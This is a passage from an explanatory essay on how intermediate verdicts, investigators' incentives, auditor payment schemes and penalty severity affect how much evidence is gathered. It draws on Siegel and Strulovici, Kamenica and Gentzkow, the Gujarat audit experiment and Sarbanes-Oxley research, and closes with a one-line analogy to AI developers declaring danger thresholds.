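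The same thing happens in the simpler example if the investigator plans ahead. At a strength of 20%, one piece of evidence can't change the verdict, but it has a 50% chance of raising the strength to 30%. Under three verdicts, a second piece is then worth 0.078 and costs 0.02, for a net gain of 0.058. A 50% chance of that gain is worth 0.029, which is more than the first piece's cost of 0.02, so the investigator should start searching. Under two verdicts, the net gain from reaching 30% is at most 0.034, however the investigator continues. A 50% chance of that is worth at most 0.017, so the investigator should not start.

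Calculating the best plan at each search cost identifies the starting strengths of evidence, in multiples of 10%, at which searching is worthwhile.

| Cost of each piece | Two verdicts | Three verdicts | Proportional sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10% to 80% | 10% to 80% | 10% to 90% |
| 0.02 | 30% and 40% | 20%, 30% and 50% | never |
| 0.07 | never | 30% | never |

When evidence is easy to gather, the third verdict makes no difference. The investigator keeps going until the strength of the evidence reaches 0% or 90%, without stopping in the range where the court would give the light sentence. Siegel and Strulovici find the same when evidence is very informative, because it rarely leaves a case in the middle. For example, an inexpensive, conclusive laboratory test will be worth running under almost any rule.

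The rule matters much more when evidence is hard to obtain, as when it takes months of accounting work or depends on reluctant witnesses. At a search cost of 0.02, the third verdict shifts search from cases at 40% to those on either side. At 0.07, search is never worthwhile with two verdicts, but with three it is still worthwhile at 30%, because a single find can move a defendant from an acquittal to a sentence that fits the evidence fairly well.

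The proportional sanction produces the most search when evidence takes little effort to find and none when it takes a lot. Planning ahead doesn't help here, because two pieces of evidence are worth twice as much as one and take twice the effort to find.

Less search can come with a lower expected loss. Starting at 30% with a cost of 0.02, the expected loss, including the cost of the best search plan, is 0.266 under two verdicts and 0.236 under three. Under the proportional sanction it is 0.210 with no search, because the sentence allows for the doubt that remains. However, the formula credits an investigation only for improving how well the sentence fits. It leaves out other things an investigation can find, such as the real culprit when the suspect is innocent, or the weakness in a company's procedures that allowed a violation.

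### Sanctions below the old threshold

Siegel and Strulovici split the convictions of a two-verdict court and leave its acquittals unchanged. They rule out a light sentence for defendants whom that court would acquit, because it would punish more innocent people. Outside criminal law, many graded systems do add a mild response to weaker evidence, such as a warning letter or a small fine when an inspector suspects a company of breaking a rule but can't prove it.

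Giving the light sentence on weaker evidence can remove the incentive to search where it was strongest. In the example, the light sentence of 1/3 does better than an acquittal at any strength above 1/6. If the court starts giving it there, the value of evidence is 0.022 at 20%, zero at 30% and 40%, and 0.033 at 50%. Under three verdicts, the incentive was strongest at 30%, just below the old threshold. An investigator with a 30% case can now impose the light sanction and close the file, because no single find would change the sanction.

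The 2015 paper finds that the best three-verdict system, without the restriction to existing convictions, would start to punish at a lower strength of evidence than the two-verdict system does. An authority that adopts this unrestricted system shouldn't expect the extra search just below the threshold that Siegel and Strulovici find for their restricted version, and may get less search there instead.

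### Deterrence, guilty pleas and the investigator's aims

The search calculation also leaves out deterrence. Siegel and Strulovici count deterrence when they choose the sentences, but they assume that the people gathering evidence consider only the facts of the case in front of them. That is plausible for a detective but less so for an agency that sets search policy for thousands of cases. Splitting the guilty verdict lowers the average sentence for a guilty person, so more people will commit the crime unless something else changes. Siegel and Strulovici show that the court can prevent this by lengthening the sentence for the strongest cases, as Lando proposed. Society is still better off, although some innocent people will then serve longer than before.

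The calculation assumes, too, that the investigator wants the most fitting sentence. Investigators who want a conviction will respond to the verdicts differently.

More than 90% of criminal cases in the United States end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant accepts a lighter sentence without a trial. The 2015 paper notes that prosecutors have less reason to gather evidence if they expect the defendant to accept a deal.

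Plea bargains also weaken the case for an intermediate verdict. In *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici (2021) let defendants admit guilt in return for a set sentence. Under their assumptions, the best trial again has only two outcomes, no punishment or the highest sentence allowed. The risk of the highest sentence makes guilty defendants more willing to plead guilty, while innocent defendants go to trial. The result depends on the assumption that changing the sentences doesn't change the evidence available to the court, so it can't show what would happen to search.

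The result can also fail when the sentence at trial is too harsh. In an example from 2015, guilty defendants face an 80% chance of a 20-year sentence at trial, so prosecutors can offer a plea of 16 years. Innocent defendants face a 40% chance of the same sentence, and those who fear it most take the plea. Trials without pleas do slightly better in this example if they give 16 years on weak evidence and 20 on strong evidence.

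### Would graded sentences be legitimate?

The main political objection to graded sentences is that they would let the state imprison people whose guilt is less than certain, weakening the limit that proof beyond reasonable doubt places on its power. Siegel and Strulovici take this objection from the legal scholar Talia Fisher, who supports graded sentences but considers it a strong argument against them. To meet it, they designed a scheme in which the court convicts only the people it would have convicted anyway and gives none of them a longer sentence, so the state gains no power over anyone.

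The reply works for that scheme but not for most others. Lando's scheme lengthens sentences in strong cases, and a proportional sanction punishes people on evidence that would lead to an acquittal under current rules. A defendant with a 10% chance of being guilty would serve a tenth of the full sentence. Lando doubted that sanctions should go so low, because a trial is too expensive to hold for a very light sentence.

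Another objection is that people who committed the same offence should get the same punishment. Lando replies that courts already treat such people differently, acquitting some and punishing others harshly.

The philosopher Martin Smith gives a different reason for doubt in *Blame, Punishment and Intermediate Options*, a response to a book by the legal scholar Federico Picinali that recommends intermediate verdicts. Smith accepts that such verdicts can make sense as a matter of calculation. Suppose convicting a guilty person is worth 5 and acquitting one is worth −5, while convicting an innocent person is worth −100 and acquitting one is worth 0. With only these two verdicts, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above about 91%. A third verdict worth 1 for the guilty and −50 for the innocent would be the best choice between about 89% and 93%.

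The range is narrow, so with these values the third verdict would affect search only in cases already close to the threshold. Because the range starts below 91%, some people whom the court would otherwise acquit would receive the third verdict. A scheme that only splits convictions avoids this.

Smith objects that people do not adjust blame to the strength of the evidence. If a reliable witness says that a student called Roger defaced some textbooks, the school principal may give Roger a week of detention. A second witness who confirms the story would make the principal more confident but would not justify a longer detention. If an alibi emerges, the principal should either reject it and keep the punishment or accept it and cancel the punishment. Cutting the detention to two days because Roger might be innocent seems plainly wrong. Smith thinks that people see criminal trials as an extension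 of ordinary blame, and that trials could lose public legitimacy if they assigned punishment differently.

Smith does not discuss search, but the example also bears on it. Smith suggests that someone who hears about a possible alibi would stop blaming Roger while trying to establish the facts. An all-or-nothing punishment gives the principal a reason to find out what happened, whereas a two-day detention would let the principal settle the matter without finding out. This resembles the doughnut hole, where the light sentence suits the doubt well enough that resolving it is not worth the effort. A critic of graded responses could fairly say that an authority should find out what happened before it punishes anyone, even when the calculation favours ending the search.

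To some extent, criminal courts already adjust punishment to the strength of the evidence. In American death penalty cases, jurors decide on the sentence after convicting the defendant, and a survey of former jurors found that lingering doubt was the most important reason they gave for mercy. Siegel and Strulovici also describe an Arizona case, *State v. May*, in which a jury that had twice failed to agree found a defendant guilty on five counts of molesting children and not guilty on two. A commentator they cite thinks the jurors compromised, because the defendant had probably molested either all of the children or none. The defendant received 75 years. Such a compromise reduces the number of convictions but does not necessarily bring the sentence close to what the evidence supports.

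Teichman argues in *Convicting With Reasonable Doubt* that established doctrines of criminal law already help match sanctions to the strength of the evidence. If so, moving from current trials to an explicitly graded system would change sanctions, and therefore search, less than the theory suggests. How much less is hard to say, because investigators can't easily predict an informal discount for weak evidence.

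The calculations assume that juries would convict at the same strength of evidence as before. Siegel and Strulovici suggest keeping the jury's verdict as it is now and letting a judge reflect any remaining doubt in the sentence. Jurors often know little about sentences, which makes the assumption more plausible, although some may hesitate to convict when they know the sentence is harsh.

### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

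Until recently, Scottish courts had three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. A "not proven" verdict acquitted the defendant and had the same legal consequences as "not guilty", so the system did not grade sentences by the strength of the evidence. The verdict could still affect the defendant's reputation by suggesting that the court had doubts about their innocence.

Siegel and Strulovici also examine splitting acquittals into two verdicts, such as "not proven" and "not guilty". If an ordinary acquittal leaves some stigma, the split lets the court clear people who are probably innocent. If it leaves none, the split attaches a stigma to people who are probably guilty. Whether society gains depends on how many of the people affected are innocent and how much the stigma harms them. The extra verdict could in principle give evidence some value even when the case is too weak to convict,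 because a defence lawyer who found a good alibi witness might turn a "not proven" into a "not guilty".

Smith doubts that the "not proven" verdict was a true intermediate option. Deserved punishment may have value, but it is less clear that a guilty person merely suffering from suspicion does. Smith considers an Italian verdict of insufficient proof, available until 1988, a better example because it had burdensome legal consequences.

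The Scottish Parliament voted by 71 to 46 in September 2025 to abolish "not proven". The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) gives the reasons: people widely misunderstood the verdict, no statute defined it, and it could leave complainers without closure and the accused with a lingering stigma. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *From three verdicts to two*, the verdict accounted for 27% of acquittals for rape and attempted rape in 2022/23, compared with 4% for murder, culpable homicide or fraud. A rape survivor who campaigned for abolition said a "not guilty" verdict would have been better, because the jury would at least have made a decision.

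The Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025, made the change. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the new rule covers trials that had not reached a set stage by 1 January 2026, when it took effect. For jury trials, that stage is the reading of the indictment to the jury. For trials without a jury, it is the point at which the first witness is sworn in.

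The government's reasons concern juries, complainers and the accused, so we can infer little from the abolition about how a third verdict affects investigators. Scottish data may not settle the question either, because the majority needed to convict rose from 8 of 15 jurors to 10 on the day of the abolition. The higher majority gives police and prosecutors a reason to gather more evidence in borderline cases, so a simple comparison of investigations before and after January 2026 would mix the effects of the two changes.

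## What changes when the investigator wants a particular result?

The investigators in the previous section wanted the sentence to fit the evidence. Many real investigators would rather have a conviction, and others, such as auditors who depend on a client's fees, would rather find nothing. They can get closer to the result they want without lying, because they usually decide what to look for and when to stop. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a prosecutor can gain from those choices alone.

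### A prosecutor who only wants convictions

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know that figure. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor gains 1 from every conviction and nothing from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses.

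Consider an example where 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor does nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get twice as many convictions with a less accurate investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. There is then incriminating evidence against 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. Each of them is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

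No other investigation would produce as many convictions. The 40 people the judge acquits are all innocent, because the prosecutor gains nothing from evidence that clears a guilty person. The evidence against the other 60 is only as strong as it has to be, because stronger evidence would incriminate fewer innocent people. The investigation doesn't help the judge, who is right about the 40 acquittals and 30 of the convictions. The judge would also have been right 70 times out of 100 by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

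The same calculation works for other thresholds. A search can't change the strength of the evidence on average, so if it always ends at either 0% or the threshold, the chance of reaching the threshold is the starting strength divided by the threshold. Here are the results for 100 defendants when the evidence starts at 30%.

| Judge's threshold | Convictions | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
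| 35% | 86 | 56 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 80% | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 31.6 | 1.6 |

The judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants in every row, so a higher threshold protects innocent people without acquitting anyone guilty. A judge who is quick to convict gets worse evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that making the two sides' preferences more similar can reduce the information that passes between them.

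The table assumes that strong evidence takes no more effort to collect than weak evidence. Suppose an investigation capable of reaching 95% took effort that the prosecutor valued at 0.35 of a conviction. A 32% chance of success wouldn't justify that effort, and all 30 guilty defendants would go free.

A prosecutor who has reached the threshold for conviction has no reason to keep investigating, because more evidence could only weaken a case that is already strong enough. There is also nothing left to find once the probability of guilt has fallen to 0%. In the 1963 case *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but a prosecutor who never orders a test has no result to disclose. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that an unexpected witness could still upset the prosecutor's plan, since the prosecutor would have to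 report that evidence too.

Aiming exactly at the threshold is also risky for a prosecutor who isn't sure where it is. If the judge in the example actually needs 55%, the investigation that was supposed to produce 60 convictions produces none. In a model by Robertson, the judge dislikes a wrongful conviction more than they like a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain from choosing the evidence, even if this aversion is very strong, but only if they don't underestimate it. *Data-Driven Persuasion* instead drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows what share of defendants are guilty.

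In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), only the judge knows the share of defendants who are guilty. If the true share were 25% instead of 30%, the investigation described above would incriminate 25 guilty and about 32 innocent people. Only 44% of those incriminated would be guilty, so the judge would acquit them all. A prosecutor who is unsure of the threshold or the share of guilty defendants therefore has a selfish reason to collect stronger evidence than the minimum needed to convict.

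### A second, lighter sanction

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method also applies to how an intermediate sanction affects this kind of investigator. The following example extends theirs and is not in their paper. Suppose the full sanction is worth 1 to the investigator and requires an 80% probability of guilt. If the initial probability is 30%, the investigator can reach 80% in 37.5% of cases, so the search is worth 0.375.

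The authority now adds an intermediate sanction that requires only a 40% probability of guilt. The investigator can reach that probability 75% of the time by gathering evidence that, out of every 100 people, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 45 who are innocent. If the intermediate sanction is worth 0.6 to the investigator, this weaker search is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. That is more than the 0.375 from searching for strong evidence, so the investigator stops at the weak evidence and never obtains a full sanction. If the intermediate sanction is worth only 0.3, the weaker search is worth 0.225, and the investigator still searches for the strong evidence.

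The break-even value is 0.5. From a low starting strength *p*, a sanction that is worth *w* and requires strength *t* brings the investigator *p* × *w*/*t* on average. Since *p* is the same for both sanctions, the investigator only needs to compare *w*/*t*. This ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the full sanction and *w*/0.4 for the intermediate one, so the intermediate sanction is better for the investigator whenever *w* is above 0.5.

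When the starting strength is already between the two thresholds, the investigator can impose the intermediate sanction without searching. From a starting strength of 60%, a search that ends at either 0% or 80% leads to the full sanction three times in four, so it is worth 0.75. The investigator could instead choose a search that ends at either 40% or 80%, each half the time. Ending at 40% still allows the intermediate sanction, so this safer search is worth 0.5 + 0.5*w*. It is better when *w* is above 0.5, the same break-even point as before.

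| Worth of the intermediate sanction | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No such sanction | full 37.5%, none 62.5% | full 75%, none 25% |
| 0.3 | full 37.5%, none 62.5% | full 75%, none 25% |
| 0.6 | intermediate 75%, none 25% | full 50%, intermediate 50% |

In the bottom right cell, the investigator keeps searching but clears nobody. Out of 100 people, 40 are innocent, and 30 of those receive the intermediate sanction. Searching for the full sanction would have cleared 25 of the 40 entirely. Above 80%, the investigator already gets the full sanction and would not search under any of these rules.

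An authority that wants strong evidence should therefore give investigators less credit for an intermediate sanction than would be proportional to the evidence it requires. The credit need not match the size of the penalty. Suppose a tax examiner can impose a 20% penalty for negligence on 50% evidence and a 75% penalty for fraud on 75% evidence. If the agency judges examiners by the money they assess, a negligence penalty earns 0.27 times as much credit as a fraud penalty. This is far below the break-even value of 0.67, so examiners will keep looking for fraud. If the agency counts files closed with a penalty, both penalties earn the same credit and examiners will settle for negligence.

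Search costs can reverse the recommendation. If searching for strong evidence costs 0.4, a 37.5% chance of a full sanction isn't enough to make the search worth starting. An intermediate sanction worth 0.6, with a search that costs 0.2, would get the investigator to search.

Under a fully proportional sanction, an investigator whose gain rises in step with the sanction has no reason to search, even if searching is free. Searching can't raise the strength of the evidence on average, so it can't raise the average sanction either. The disinterested investigator in the previous section still had a weak incentive to search under the same rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results also cover sanctions that rise unevenly. Suppose the evidence has a strength of 30%. If the sanction rises quickly at first and then levels off, for example as the square root of the strength, it is 0.55 without a search and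 only 0.30 on average if a search reveals the truth, so the investigator does best to learn nothing. If the sanction is the square of the strength, which rises slowly at first, it is 0.09 without a search and 0.30 on average with the truth, so the investigator wants to find out everything.

### When the client pays the auditor

An auditor who wants a clean result has the same kind of power. Suppose a regulator believes 60% of plants exceed a pollution limit and takes action only when a violation is more than 50% likely. For every 100 plants, the auditor could design tests that clear all 40 compliant plants and 40 of the 60 violators. Each cleared plant is then 50% likely to be in violation, so the regulator takes no action against any of the 80.

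Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the investigator reports results truthfully, but many environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did not. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions on three visits a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Proper sampling and laboratory tests would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Auditors evidently skipped many of the measurements. Under the rules, dishonest auditors could lose their certificates, but hardly anyone checked their work.

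The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. They chose the auditor for each of these plants at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

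Back-checks at plants under the old system often contradicted the auditors' reports. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded the limit. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Like the prosecutor's evidence, the false readings were only just good enough. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may have found it cheaper to report a reading just under the limit by default than to document a very low one.

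Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors choosing to join the scheme can't explain the change. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, 39% of the particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

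The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

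The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. An accurate audit therefore seriously threatened only the worst polluters, who did nearly all of the cleaning up.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The best clue is that reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. That comparison is not randomized, and something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since an unmonitored auditor could keep the money.

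The legal penalties for plants and auditors stayed the same throughout, so the extra measuring and honesty came from changing who paid the auditors and checking their work. Paying auditors for accuracy also avoids a problem with paying them for each violation they find, because they earn nothing by overstating pollution. However, the results cover only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

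### Just below the disclosure line

American companies also choose and pay their auditors. Since 2004, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required many of them to obtain an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve payments. Auditors and managers grade flaws in these controls as deficiencies, significant deficiencies or material weaknesses. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material error in the accounts. Companies have to disclose only material weaknesses to investors, so a small difference in judgement can decide whether the public hears about a flaw.

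Bedard and Graham (2011) studied about 4,000 deficiencies from 44 audit engagements in 2004 and 2005 and found that managers had often graded a deficiency as less severe than the auditor did. The Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Report Recommends No New SOX 404(b) Exemptions* (2011) describes an SEC staff review of such research. Auditors, alone or with the client, found more of the weaknesses than companies did by themselves. Companies had initially given a lower grade to most of the flaws that auditors classed as significant deficiencies or material weaknesses. Companies were also more likely to disclose material weaknesses in the fourth quarter, when auditors spent the most time on site.

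The pattern fits a company that wants to stay below the disclosure line, but it has other possible explanations. Managers may know less than auditors about how to grade a flaw. They also have all year to find and fix problems, and the ones they fix early may never be graded, which would make auditors look better at finding flaws. Even so, the auditors' second opinion moved many flaws into a more serious class.

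Auditors miss or fail to report many weaknesses too. Rice (2011) describes a study with Weber of companies that had misstated their accounts. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness during the misstatement period, and that share fell over time. Managers' and auditors' incentives both helped explain which weaknesses were disclosed.

An auditor may have found an undisclosed weakness and graded it too low, or never found it. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka studied this in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, using confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of company auditors. They found that auditors' failure to detect the relevant controls was a significant and overlooked reason for unreported weaknesses, and that poor incentives and a lack of expertise both contributed to it. Search effort therefore matters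 as well as grading, although it is hard to tell from the data whether an auditor didn't want to look or didn't know where to look.

Auditors have a commercial reason to avoid looking for problems. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, compared audit offices by the number of material weaknesses they reported. Each additional weakness was associated with 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees over the following year. These figures exclude clients that left after receiving a bad report, so they suggest that an office's reputation deters other companies. The association was stronger when the client was large or the weakness severe. Offices that report many weaknesses may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure, but clients that left them were more likely to move to offices that reported few.

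Cowle and Rowe also describe a lawsuit in which Mauro Botta, a former senior manager at PricewaterhouseCoopers, alleged that the firm overlooked control problems to please clients. Botta claimed to have been told to "raise the threshold of precision of the control to make it pass". If true, this would be a case of adjusting the test to get the desired result. The share of auditors' opinions that reported a material weakness fell from 15.88% after the law took effect to 4.87% in 2018. Better controls could explain much of that fall, but so could auditors reporting less.

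Disclosing an internal control weakness can hurt a company if its accounts later turn out to be wrong. Weber and colleagues compared companies that had disclosed a weakness before correcting their accounts with companies that hadn't. Those that had were about 6% more likely to face SEC enforcement, 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action and 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). According to the study's press release, an earlier disclosure may make it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about the problem. An auditor who reports a weakness therefore gives the authorities useful evidence and takes a somewhat higher risk of losing the client.

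In 2011 the SEC staff recommended against exempting more companies from the auditor's opinion on their controls, noting that companies with one had to correct their accounts less often. In 2020 the SEC nevertheless exempted certain companies with low revenues (Federal Register, *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, 2020). Their managers still have to assess the controls, but no outside auditor has to check the assessment.

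### What an auditor risks by not looking

Liability for missed problems gives auditors a reason to search that may outweigh the risk of losing a client. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a client has a material weakness. Extra testing would cost $30,000 and would certainly find any weakness, and reporting one would cost the auditor $200,000 in lost fees on average. The expected cost of looking is $30,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $70,000.

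If the auditor doesn't look, there is a 10% chance that a later scandal will expose an existing weakness. With liability of $1 million, the expected cost of not looking is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million = $20,000, so the auditor doesn't examine the controls. Looking becomes worthwhile only when the liability exceeds $3.5 million. If the chance of exposure were 20%, that threshold would fall to $1.75 million.

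The result also depends on what the auditor is liable for. If the law punishes only auditors who knew about a weakness and kept quiet, an auditor who never looks faces no liability. Raising the penalty may then persuade an auditor who has found a weakness to report it, but it gives auditors no reason to start looking.

The nearest evidence on whether accountability increases auditors' effort comes from PCAOB inspections, not lawsuits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that after critical inspections, auditors issued more adverse opinions to clients whose controls warranted them. They also charged higher fees, which suggests that they did more work. In the cases studied, inspectors criticized auditors for not carrying out tests that might have revealed a weakness, or for misjudging how serious a flaw was, rather than for missing a known weakness.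 Under inspections of this kind, auditors face consequences for not looking, even if nothing ever goes wrong at the client.

Auditors can weaken the effect if they know when an inspection is coming. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied the checks that the largest audit firms run on their own work in the United States. The partners in charge of audits could predict when the firm would inspect them and which of their audits it would pick, and their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. The auditors in Gujarat knew that 20% of their readings would face a back-check, but they couldn't tell which ones.

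## Can a penalty be too severe for anyone to act on the evidence?

Inspectors and detectives often pass their evidence to someone else, such as a prosecutor, a judge or a senior official, who decides whether to act on it. That person may demand stronger proof when the penalty is heavier, a possibility the earlier examples mostly left out. If so, weak and middling evidence that once led to a sanction no longer does, and an investigator who expects this has less reason to collect it.

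### How a heavier fine raises the proof people want

In Becker's account, an authority chooses the size of a fine and the probability of conviction separately. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that an authority can't do this when a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors decide how much doubt is reasonable, and they tolerate less of it when a wrongful conviction would carry a heavier penalty.

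The tax examiner in the first section set a threshold by weighing the two kinds of mistake, and a juror can do the same. If acquitting a guilty person does harm *A* and convicting an innocent one does harm *C*, the juror should convict when the probability of guilt is above *C*/(*A* + *C*). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and about 91% (10/11) if a wrongful conviction is ten times worse.

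Many people mistakenly read that 91% into the remark by William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) explains that the threshold doesn't determine how many errors of each kind a court makes. Suppose that, on the evidence, 50 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and another 50 are each 10% likely. A court with a 91% threshold would, on average, convict 2.5 innocent people and acquit 5 guilty ones, a ratio of two to one.

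The formula shows how a fine can defeat its own purpose. Suppose jurors value the harm of a wrongful acquittal at $10,000 and that of a wrongful conviction at the amount of the fine. Suppose also that, of every 100 guilty defendants, 80 face evidence that is at least 50% strong, 50 face evidence at least 80% strong, 20 at least 90% and 5 at least 95%.

| Fine | Proof jurors require | Convicted, per 100 guilty | Average fine per guilty defendant |
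|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 80 | $8,000 |
| $40,000 | 80% | 50 | $20,000 |
| $90,000 | 90% | 20 | $18,000 |
| $190,000 | 95% | 5 | $9,500 |

Raising the fine from $10,000 to $40,000 increases the cost of offending, but raising it further reduces that cost. Andreoni concludes that imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime, and that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. The formula also supports linking fines to severity. If an offence is serious enough that jurors put the cost of a wrongful acquittal at $90,000, they need to be only 50% sure of guilt to impose a $90,000 fine.

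In Andreoni's argument, strong enough evidence still leads to a conviction. In a model from Huey (2024), *Institutional Design of Criminal Justice Processes*, a penalty can be so severe that no evidence is enough. Each juror has an ideal sentence for a guilty defendant and wants no sentence for an innocent one, and the juror's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the actual sentence and the ideal one. If the law fixes the sentence, the juror convicts only when the probability of guilt is above the fixed sentence divided by twice the ideal one. A juror who considers five years right would need a probability above 50% to convict if the fixed sentence were five years, and above 80% if it were eight. At ten years or more, the juror would acquit a defendant who was certainly guilty, because a sentence twice the ideal length seems as bad as no sentence. If the juror could choose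 the sentence, any probability of guilt above zero would be enough to convict, but the sentence would be shorter when the probability was lower.

### Why officials resist harsh laws and apply mild ones

The legal scholar Dan Kahan gave a different reason for this reluctance in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000). He observed that as legislators expanded liability for date rape, domestic violence and drunk driving, police became less likely to arrest, prosecutors to charge and jurors to convict. They feel a duty to enforce the law but are reluctant to condemn behaviour that many people around them tolerate. They usually enforce a mild law, and their enforcement leads more people to condemn the behaviour, so legislators can later raise the penalty without much resistance. If the law starts out harsh, most officials and jurors refuse to enforce it, and their open refusal strengthens the attitude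 that the law was supposed to change.

Whether more evidence would help an investigator depends on which account is right. Andreoni's jurors doubt that the defendant is guilty, so better evidence can persuade them. Kahan's officials may have no doubt about guilt and still think the punishment excessive, in which case more evidence won't help.

The best field evidence that severity affects verdicts comes from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) uses the court's records from 1772 to 1871, when Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. It compares changes in verdicts for those offences with changes for others over the same period. It also examines the American Revolution, when Britain temporarily stopped transporting convicts overseas. Juries convicted more often after both changes,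 and the effect was large and lasting. The evidence from the halt in transportation is weaker because it only compares verdicts before and after, and the war may have affected the courts in other ways.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Hjalmarsson applied the finding to the whole chain of enforcement, saying that making drug trafficking a capital offence might not deter anyone if police, prosecutors, juries and judges thought the punishment disproportionate. Huey describes a study of Maryland judges that is consistent with this. Officials had accidentally miscalculated some of the sentences recommended by voluntary guidelines, and judges followed the errors more closely when they favoured leniency. Each month wrongly left out of a recommendation shortened the actual sentence by 13 days on average, while each month wrongly added lengthened it by 4 days.

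Courts also have ways to avoid choosing between a harsh penalty and none. A jury can sometimes return a verdict of manslaughter instead of murder, or larceny instead of robbery. Teichman points to special offences that legislators have made easier to prove and given lighter penalties. In some American cases, trial judges have encouraged deadlocked juries to convict by promising to be lenient. Where such options exist, middling evidence can still be useful even if the main offence carries a severe penalty. However, Siegel and Strulovici consider lesser verdicts a poor way to express doubt, because each one corresponds to a precise charge. A jury that doubts whether the defendant was at the scene has no reason to think manslaughter more likely than murder.

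### When an investigator expects no action

In the tax example from the first section, whether the examiner's week of checking can change the response depends on how strong the evidence is at the start and how much proof officials require.

| Proof officials require | Files for which one check can matter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% to 83% |
| 80% | 20% to 95% |
| 90% | 36% to 98% |
| 95% | 54% to 99% |

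Most files start out weak, so a heavier fine that raises the required proof is likely to reduce the number worth opening.

A more severe penalty has the opposite effect on files that already look strong. A file at 90% needs no more work if officials require 50%, but it needs another check if they require 95%. An examiner who plans ahead may also keep working on a file that starts at 30%, since two independent finds would bring it to about 99%. A more severe penalty can therefore lead an office to open fewer files and spend longer on each. It makes all search pointless only when no evidence would persuade the official, as with Huey's juror when the sentence is fixed at ten years.

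These conclusions about search come from models like Siegel and Strulovici's, in which investigators want the right outcome and know how courts will respond. Andreoni, Kahan, and Bindler and Hjalmarsson all address whether people act on evidence, but none of them measured how hard anyone looked for it. The claim that inspectors stop looking because a penalty is too severe to use is an inference from both kinds of work, and it applies equally to AI developers who may be reluctant to declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

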